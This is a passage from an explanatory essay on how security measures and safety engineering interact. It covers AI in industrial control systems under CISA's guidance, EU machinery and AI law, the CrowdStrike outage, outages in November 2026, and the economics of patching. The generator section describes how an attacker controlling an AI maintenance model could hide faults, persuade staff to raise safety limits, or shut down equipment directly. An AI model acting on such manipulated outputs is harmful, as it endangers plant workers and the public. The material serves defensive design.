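The networks inside cars are still not secure. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven new flaws in the communication standards that will connect the computers in future cars. The flaws could let attackers take control of important driver-assistance functions. The new standard's core rules for sending messages and handling errors also keep every known security weakness of the older versions. An attacker who gets into such a car through an app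 may therefore be able to reach other parts as easily as the researchers did in the Jeep.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants

A power station or waterworks has many more connected devices than a car, and some are decades old. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre published joint advice on adding AI to such plants. Seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-authored it.

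CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process.

| Level | What it contains | How plants use or could use AI there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | The devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
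| 2 | Operators' screens and control systems for one production line | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and stored records | Models predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents improve workflows and analyse exported data |

Models that make numerical predictions mostly run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. A false answer from a language model on the business network usually affects the plant only if a person acts on it, whereas a faulty model in a level 1 controller can move a valve directly.

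But AI can also weaken the separation between levels. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, which gives outsiders a new way into equipment that used to be hard to reach. The agencies advise owners to ask whether such a product can work without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and to agree on when they can switch off its AI features.

The guidance lists cybersecurity among ten kinds of risk. The agencies warn that attackers can manipulate data, models and software to produce wrong results or bypass safety measures. This can make the plant unavailable or dangerous, and the compromise can spread to other systems.

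Most of the other risks don't require an attacker, so excellent security would leave many hazards in place, as in Weiss's insulin pump example. Poor sensor data and gradual changes in production can make a model less accurate, which reduces safety and availability. If nobody can tell why a model made a decision, engineers need longer to recover from a failure. False alarms can shut equipment down unnecessarily and distract operators from a real danger. Operators who rely on AI may forget how to run the plant without it.

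However, an attacker can exploit several of these weaknesses. If a model raises false alarms every night, operators will learn to ignore it, and an intruder who can cause such alarms may do so for weeks before the real attack. If staff can no longer run the plant by hand, they also have no good way to keep it working while they remove the intruder. Training them in manual operation therefore makes the plant safer after both an attack and an ordinary breakdown.

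### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and its partners conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. They reason that these models can invent plausible but false answers and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on their own. This argument is about accidental error, so it would apply even if nobody attacked the plant.

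Language models have improved a great deal in the year since then, so a reader might wonder whether the advice is out of date. One reason to keep it is that a low failure rate is hard to demonstrate. Each shut-off channel on the storage tank fails once in 1,000 demands. To show with 95% confidence that a language model does at least as well, engineers would need *n* tests without a single failure, where

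0.999^n ≤ 0.05

which gives about 3,000 tests. These would have to resemble real emergencies, and most plants have recorded very few. If the supplier replaced the model with a new version, the engineers would have to start again. A simple electronic trip that stops a turbine above a certain speed is much easier to test, because it has one input and one thing to do.

Even then, the figure would not cover an attacker who looks for inputs the engineers did not test. The agencies note that AI may also be too slow for the strict timing of some industrial processes and may not meet safety certification standards.

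A plant can still use a language model to search its manuals or summarise a night's alarms. But if an operator with two minutes to act follows the model's summary without checking it, the summary has in effect determined a safety decision that is formally the operator's.

### One generator, connected in two ways

The guidance includes a fictional plan to use AI to predict when an industrial generator will need maintenance. The goal is to detect likely failures 30 days in advance and to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed in the plan is that a wrong prediction could lead the company to replace equipment too early. The plan leaves out the more dangerous error, which is giving no warning when a part is about to break.

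The harm either mistake can do depends on how engineers connect the model. The fictional plan doesn't compare ways of connecting it, but there is enough advice elsewhere in the guidance to do so. Suppose a company with 50 generators is choosing between an *advisory design* and a *control design*.

In the advisory design, a computer in the plant sends sensor readings to the business network through a one-way link. This can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so no software can send anything back. The model reads the data and recommends repairs, and a maintenance planner decides what to do. The agencies prefer designs like this, in which the plant pushes data out and nobody outside has permanent access.

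In the control design, the supplier's model has a permanent login to the plant's control network. It can read any sensor, change alarm limits, and adjust or stop a generator by itself.

An attacker who takes over the model in the advisory design can hide a worn bearing or invent faults until the company takes healthy generators out of service. The attacker can also steal the exported data, which might help in planning a more precise attack later. The one-way link prevents the attacker from sending commands to the generators, but the attacker may be able to get staff to make a harmful change, for instance by having the model recommend a higher vibration limit because "the sensor reads high". The agencies therefore suggest teaching staff to check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses.

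With the control design, the same attacker needs no help from the staff. He could raise the vibration limit himself and run a damaged generator at full power with people beside it. He could also stop all 50 generators on the coldest evening of the year, or use the model's login to try to reach other equipment. An independent mechanical trip might still prevent the worst damage to a generator. But if the protection runs on software he can reach with that login, he may be able to disable it first, as the intruders at the Saudi refinery could have done with Triton.

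**What an accidental error can do.** Suppose each generator develops a serious fault once in five years, which makes ten faults a year among the 50. The model checks every generator once a day, finds nine of the ten faults, and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. That makes

50 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 18

false alarms a year, twice as many as the real ones. In the advisory design, a technician inspects 18 healthy generators. In the control design, 18 healthy generators may stop without warning.

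The calculation treats the false alarms as independent, but a bad software update could easily produce 50 on the same morning. A planner who received 50 urgent recommendations at once would suspect the model. Under the control design, however, the model could shut down the whole fleet before anyone had checked the alarms. The agencies warn that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators become aware of them.

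A fault that the model misses is a problem whichever connection is used. The generator's ordinary protection should stop the machine before the part breaks, as long as nobody has changed the limits. Routine inspections also help, but if the company cancelled them because the model seemed so good, the advisory design is less safe than it looks.

In the advisory design, the model can't react within seconds or reduce the load on a worn bearing while the plant waits for a technician. It can't request a more detailed vibration reading, because the link carries data in only one direction. The sending computer gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so engineers usually have it send some of the data more than once. The supplier can't repair anything inside the plant remotely, and somebody has to read the recommendations and act on them.

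These losses are small for this task. A prediction made 30 days in advance leaves plenty of time for a person to check it, so permanent control would save little work while adding a lot of danger. The trade-off is different for a task such as balancing electrical loads, where waiting for a person would defeat the purpose.

A compromise for such tasks is to let the model request a few specific actions and have a separate controller enforce limits on them. For example, the controller might accept requests to reduce a generator's output by up to 10% and reject everything else. An attacker who controlled the model could then reduce the company's power output by a tenth but could not overload a machine. The company would accept this possible loss of availability so that the model can act quickly. The agencies also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control whenever the AI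 fails. A plant with this fallback can disconnect a suspicious model without stopping its generators.

### What European law requires of manufacturers

The agencies' guidance is voluntary and mainly for plant operators. In the European Union, three laws put duties on manufacturers of machines and AI systems, and all three connect protection against attackers with protection from harm.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers products from factory presses to mobile robots. It requires manufacturers to identify the software and data a machine needs to be safe, and to protect them against "accidental or intentional corruption". Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable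 malicious attempts to cause such a situation. The machine must keep evidence of both authorised and unauthorised changes to its safety-related software.

Because of the words "or intentional", a manufacturer who protected the software only with a checksum like Alice's, which Eve could recompute, would find it hard to argue that the protection against tampering was adequate.

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accidents and attacks in neighbouring paragraphs and applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. They may use technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The systems must also withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in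 the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. argue that robustness and cybersecurity both demand resilience against disruptions of performance. A manufacturer still needs separate evidence of robustness and of cybersecurity.

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, including those to users' health and safety, and design the product accordingly. They may not sell it with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must limit its attack surface, protect its essential functions so that they remain available after an incident, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Cars that need type approval follow separate cybersecurity rules instead.

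In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the AI Act and changed how it applies to machinery. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, notes that an official correction also moved the start date of the Machinery Regulation by six days. The dates below are current as of December 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
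| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including protection against corruption |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as safety components in electricity supply |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the remaining duties of manufacturers |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in certain regulated products; latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

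Machinery has a separate entry in the last row because Article 15 no longer applies to it directly. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says this reorganises the duties without removing them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those prepared for the AI Act, which are also late.

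The interval between January 2027 and August 2028 could matter for a robot that uses a camera to avoid people. If an intruder edits the robot's software after 20 January 2027, the rule on corruption clearly applies. It applies less clearly to a printed pattern that makes the camera overlook a person, because the software and data remain intact. The manufacturer would still have to consider foreseeable malicious attempts against the control system, but the more specific requirements for AI may not apply until August 2028.

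The July amendments also affect the company with 50 generators. AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it only optimises performance without affecting safety. The model in the control design would probably qualify, because a wrong command could injure someone. The advisory model probably would not, unless the company stopped its routine inspections and relied on the model's warnings to keep people safe. How the company connects the model can therefore determine which legal duties apply, as well as how much damage an attacker can do.

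The manufacturer of a walking warehouse robot that goes on sale in spring 2028 would need to assess the risk that a stranger within Bluetooth range could cause an injury. It would also have to show how the robot rejects commands hidden in a Wi-Fi password, how the robot protects its safety software and records changes to it, and how customers will get updates. The manufacturer could not assume that the emergency stop would work during an attack.

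After the sale, the manufacturer would have to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting a flaw. This duty would not cover a flaw like Laflamme's if only a researcher had found it and nobody had used it in an attack, but the manufacturer would still have to fix it.

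## When security measures cause outages or hazards

When a manufacturer supplies security updates for a robot over five years, each update changes a working machine. A mistake in an update can stop the robot or prevent it from detecting people. Other security measures carry similar risks, because each one adds either a part that can fail or a rule that can block someone who should have access.

### Locks, fires and cockpit doors

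Whoever installs an electric lock has to decide whether it opens or stays shut when the power fails. A *fail-safe* lock opens so that people can get out, which suits a building that might catch fire, while a *fail-secure* lock stays shut so that nobody can get in, which suits a vault.

A door locked to prevent theft can also trap people in a fire. In 1911, 146 people died in a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York, many of them on a floor where a door to the stairs was locked, apparently to prevent theft. Modern buildings mostly avoid this conflict because thieves and people fleeing a fire usually approach the door from opposite sides, so a fail-secure lock can have an ordinary handle on the inside that works without electricity.

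After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that resist bullets and force. These doors protect a flight only if the dangerous person is outside the cockpit. In case both pilots are unconscious, a crew member outside an Airbus A320 cockpit can type an emergency code, which unlocks the door after a short delay if nobody inside responds. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so a pilot can refuse entry with a switch, which also disables the keypad for several minutes.

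On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and set the aircraft to descend. The captain knocked, called out and tried to break the door down. After about ten minutes the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The door worked as designed. Its lock was fail-safe by the usual definition, because it would have unlocked if the power had failed, but that definition covers only a loss of power, not misuse by somebody with a right to be inside. Removing the switch would have let the captain back in, but it would also let in a hijacker who had the code. European regulators instead recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times, and relaxed the advice the next year. The crash shows that a measure that protects passengers from one attacker can leave them helpless against another. It doesn't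 show that the doors have caused more deaths than they have prevented, because nobody can count the hijackings they have deterred.

Software also needs a rule for what happens when a safeguard fails. Suppose a hospital uses a program to check a language model's answers about drug doses, and the program crashes. The hospital can block all answers until someone repairs the program, or let them through unchecked. Blocking is better if doctors can look up the dose in a book. If a model regulates a patient's ventilator, disconnecting the model may be more dangerous than letting it run unchecked, and the designers need to provide a simpler controller that can take over.

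### Delays, lockouts and outdated assessments

Security checks can make urgent messages arrive too late. When a fault occurs on a power line, a device in the substation may have about three milliseconds to get a message to the circuit breaker. A small processor can take longer than that just to handle a digital signature. Engineers can instead use a message authentication code, which is based on a shared secret key and is much faster to compute. But an intruder who steals the key from one device can then forge messages from the others that share it.

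A check is also one more thing that must work. If a service is up 99.9% of the time and has to consult a login server that is also up 99.9% of the time, and the two fail independently, users can get in

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8%

of the time. Their downtime doubles, from 8.8 to 17.5 hours a year. Certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity to one another, fail in a more predictable way, since each has an expiry date. In December 2018 an expired certificate in equipment software from Ericsson cut off mobile data for about a day on Britain's O2 network, which had some 32 million users.

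Account lockouts can keep operators out of a control system when they urgently need access. Blocking an account after five wrong passwords stops someone who is guessing, but an operator responding to an alarm may also mistype a password five times. An attacker who knows an operator's user name can cause a denial of service by entering wrong passwords until the account locks. Many hospitals have a "break-glass" procedure, named after fire alarms, which gives staff immediate access in an emergency and records it for review. Because the procedure deliberately weakens access control, it works only if somebody reads those records.

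Updates also conflict with safety engineering over time, because the infusion pump on the ward stops matching the one that was evaluated. If the manufacturer updates the software every month and engineers reassess it once a year, the pump runs the evaluated version for only one month in twelve. Reassessing every update would be expensive and would delay fixes that patients need. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by enforcing the maximum dose in a small controller that has no network connection, seldom needs an update, and is isolated from the software that changes often.

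### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest outage caused by a security product so far began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The product was Falcon, software from the American company CrowdStrike that checks computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the *kernel*, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can monitor almost everything and malware cannot easily switch it off. But a crash in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

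That morning CrowdStrike sent out a file of new detection rules. According to the company's analysis, rules of this type had 21 fields, but the software that applied them supplied only 20 values to compare with those fields. The mismatch had caused no trouble for months because every earlier rule accepted anything in the last field, so the software never had to look for the missing value. One of the new rules required a particular value there. When the software tried to read a twenty-first value, it read memory outside its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

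CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. However, large organisations had installed Falcon on the computers they most wanted to protect. Hospitals postponed operations, some emergency call centres in the United States had trouble taking calls, and the airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

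Withdrawing the file did not fix most of the computers that had already crashed. They crashed again each time they started, usually before they could download the correction, so someone had to go to each machine, start it in a restricted mode and delete the file. At ten minutes each, 10,000 computers would take one technician 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. Many disks were also encrypted, so the technician first had to type a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. Encryption, which protects data on stolen laptops, therefore slowed the repair of a failure caused by another security product. Ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the affected software was running again.

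CrowdStrike did not yet use *staged release* for these files, sending them to a few machines first, as Cloudflare now does with most configuration changes. Customers could already choose to run an older version of the Falcon program, but the setting did not apply to files of detection rules, which went to everyone at once. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour. Around 85,000 would have crashed and stopped reporting to the company, and the other 8.4 million would probably have been spared. (Trying the file on a few of its own computers first would very probably have been enough.)

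CrowdStrike released the rules quickly because they were meant to detect new attack techniques. Releasing them to 1% of customers an hour early would have left the other 99% without them for that hour. The delay would have mattered little on 19 July but could matter more during a fast-moving attack, so a company that releases in stages also needs a way to shorten the stages. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

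### Five outages in November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, five large American organisations had serious computer failures, and many people suspected an attack. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The companies also said they had no evidence of a cyberattack, and the stated causes differ.

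| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams, Copilot and other services | A defect in a July update, which heavy load exposed |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic control network | A flood of messages after a router installation |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and transfers, which were delayed | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
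| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music, AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal classified network | Maintenance, which officials tied to security patches |

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes an outage that Microsoft blamed on a July update to the gateway servers that pass traffic to its email service. The update made processes on a server queue for the same resource, and the queuing was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft missed the problem because it had concentrated its load tests on older machines with fewer cores. The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble before the outage.

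On 12 November nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had about 16% more work. Traffic from Teams moved to the same gateway, and Microsoft (2026) adds that North American use was at its peak. When a server stopped responding, the system passed its traffic to healthy ones. This redundancy normally hides the loss of a server, but here it spread the failure because the healthy servers then hit the same defect. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* puts the disruption at almost 24 hours.

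Staged release would have greatly helped CrowdStrike's customers, but it would have done little here because the defect caused no visible errors at first. Microsoft's usual rollback tools also could not quickly undo a change that was months old. The company has not disclosed the purpose of the July update, so outsiders cannot tell whether a security measure caused the outage.

The FAA's outage came from a modernisation project. A technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in Arkansas, on a fibre line with a fault he did not know about (NPR, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the technician forced the change through, which set off a "firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line. These signals, roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, destabilised 17 of the FAA's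 22 en route control centres (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026).

The parties disagree about what is to blame. Bedford calls a bad installation the preliminary root cause, while L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the installed device, replies that the device performed "exactly as it was configured" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). All three accounts could be partly true, and none involves a security patch.

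The FAA responded by stopping departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. This was fail-safe, since aircraft on the ground don't need the network to keep them apart. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it does not attribute every one directly to the halt.

Only the NSA's outage has been officially linked to security work. The agency itself cited routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days. According to a source cited in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), the agency staggered its employees' arrivals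 because logging in placed the heaviest load on the recovering network, and classified national security work continued.

A much broader explanation that circulated that week blamed the outages on hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that unnamed people told The Washington Sun that this was the view of bank executives and the NSA, but Stanciuc's outlet could not verify this. The explanation fits what Clayton said about the NSA, and it could be true of JPMorgan Chase and Apple, which have said little about their bug and update, respectively, but it doesn't fit the FAA's router. The public evidence therefore supports it for one of the five outages.

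Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, relays another view, that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". That is more plausible if such failures are common. If large outages occur independently and average one a week, the chance that at least one week in a year has five or more is about 17%. If they average one a fortnight, the chance is about 1%. Nobody has published a count that would show which rate is closer to the truth, and once people are alarmed, journalists report small failures they would otherwise have ignored.

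### Why companies have less time to test

AI is increasing the number of repairs that companies have to make. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose each fix has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something that matters to a particular company. The chance that at least one of them does so is

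1 − 0.9999^170 ≈ 1.7%

for the older update and

1 − 0.9999^1,400 ≈ 13%

for the newer one, even though each fix is as carefully made as before. September's update gives some idea of what can happen. Harper (2026), in *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos*, counts 974 security updates, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday*, lists problems with remote access, virtual machines and USB audio. Microsoft had to issue an emergency repair for the repair.

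Delaying a security update has also become riskier. Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the software before and after the change. This used to require a skilled person and often a lot of time. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use language models and agents for this work. A company that postpones an update to test it may therefore be giving attackers the time they need to exploit the flaw.

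AI also helps defenders find flaws, and each flaw they repair is one fewer for attackers to use. But defenders have to install hundreds of repairs without breaking anything, while an attacker needs only one that a company has not yet installed. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the NSA's outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that AI helped find the PHP flaws, but Matishak wrote during the outage that it was not known whether AI or a person had found the flaw involved.

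### Install now or wait

A company deciding when to install an update can compare two expected losses. For any waiting time,

expected loss = (chance of a faulty update × cost of an outage) + (chance of an attack while waiting × cost of an attack)

Waiting reduces the first part, because tests or other customers' complaints may reveal a fault. It increases the second.

Suppose the hospital has an update for the computers that run its triage model. These figures are invented:

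- The update has a 1% chance of causing an outage, which would cost $1 million.
- A one-day trial on a few computers would lower that chance to 0.4%, and a week of testing would lower it to 0.2%.
- A successful attack would cost $5 million.
- Once attackers have a working method, the hospital faces a 0.1% chance of a successful attack for each day it has not installed the update.

If attackers need 30 days to develop a method, a week of testing carries no risk of attack. Its expected loss is 0.002 × $1 million = $2,000. If attackers need only two days, the hospital is exposed for the last five days of the week. That adds 5 × 0.001 × $5 million = $25,000, for a total of $27,000.

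| When the hospital installs | Attackers need 30 days | Attackers need 2 days | Attackers already have a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| After a one-day trial | $4,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| After a week of testing | $2,000 | $27,000 | $37,000 |

Testing for a week is the best choice if attackers are slow but the worst if they are fast. The one-day trial is always the best choice or close to it, which is a reason to invest in quick tests. However, its advantage in the last column is small. If the daily chance of an attack were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the trial would cost $14,000 and the hospital should install at once.

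The chance of an attack is the least certain figure, but the hospital does not need to know it exactly. Testing for a week saves $8,000 in expected outage costs compared with installing immediately, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a $5 million attack during that week is below 0.16%, or about one in 600. Security staff may find it easier to judge whether the risk is above or below that threshold than to estimate it.

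For other equipment, it can be better to test a security update before installing it. A plant's safety controller might sit behind a one-way link that lowers the daily chance of an attack to 0.001%, even if attackers already have a method. If a faulty update or an attack would each cost $20 million, installing the update at once has an expected loss of $200,000. Testing it for a week first reduces the expected loss to $41,400, of which $40,000 comes from remaining faults and $1,400 from the risk of an attack. The isolation makes the update less dangerous by giving engineers time to test it.

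Organizations have suffered serious harm by delaying security updates. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry malware exploited in May, and the malware still disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Those trusts had two months to test the fix thoroughly before the attack, while a company that receives an update today may have only a few days.

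The calculation leaves out what other organisations do. If every hospital waits a week for others to find the faults, nobody finds them. If they all install the same faulty update on the same morning, the hospital cannot send its patients elsewhere, so an outage costs more than $1 million. Staged release deals with both problems because the supplier decides which customers install the update first. However, neither staged release nor a week of testing by a customer with an ordinary load can reveal a defect like Microsoft's, which appeared only under an unusual load.

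### Whether more security makes a system safer

The Germanwings crash and the CrowdStrike outage show that more security does not always make a system safer. An airliner with a weaker cockpit door might have survived that flight, and a hospital without Falcon would have kept its computers running on 19 July 2024. But that airliner would also be easier to hijack, and that hospital more vulnerable to ransomware. The evidential reading of "prerequisite" requires only that a safety argument account for attackers, and neither case is a reason to leave them out.

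Engineers who examine a pump or a brake ask what happens when it stops. They need to ask the same about a lock, a certificate or a monitoring program, and to know who can override it in an emergency and how staff would restore the system if it failed everywhere at once. CrowdStrike's customers had bought its product to prevent outages, and many had no plan for an outage that the product caused.

Going by the stated causes, better defences against attackers would have prevented none of the five November outages, and work on such defences caused one of them. To avoid their outages, Microsoft needed load tests on its newer servers, and the FAA needed a technician who knew that the fibre line was faulty. We cannot tell from a single week how often attacks would have succeeded if the same organisations had spent less on security.
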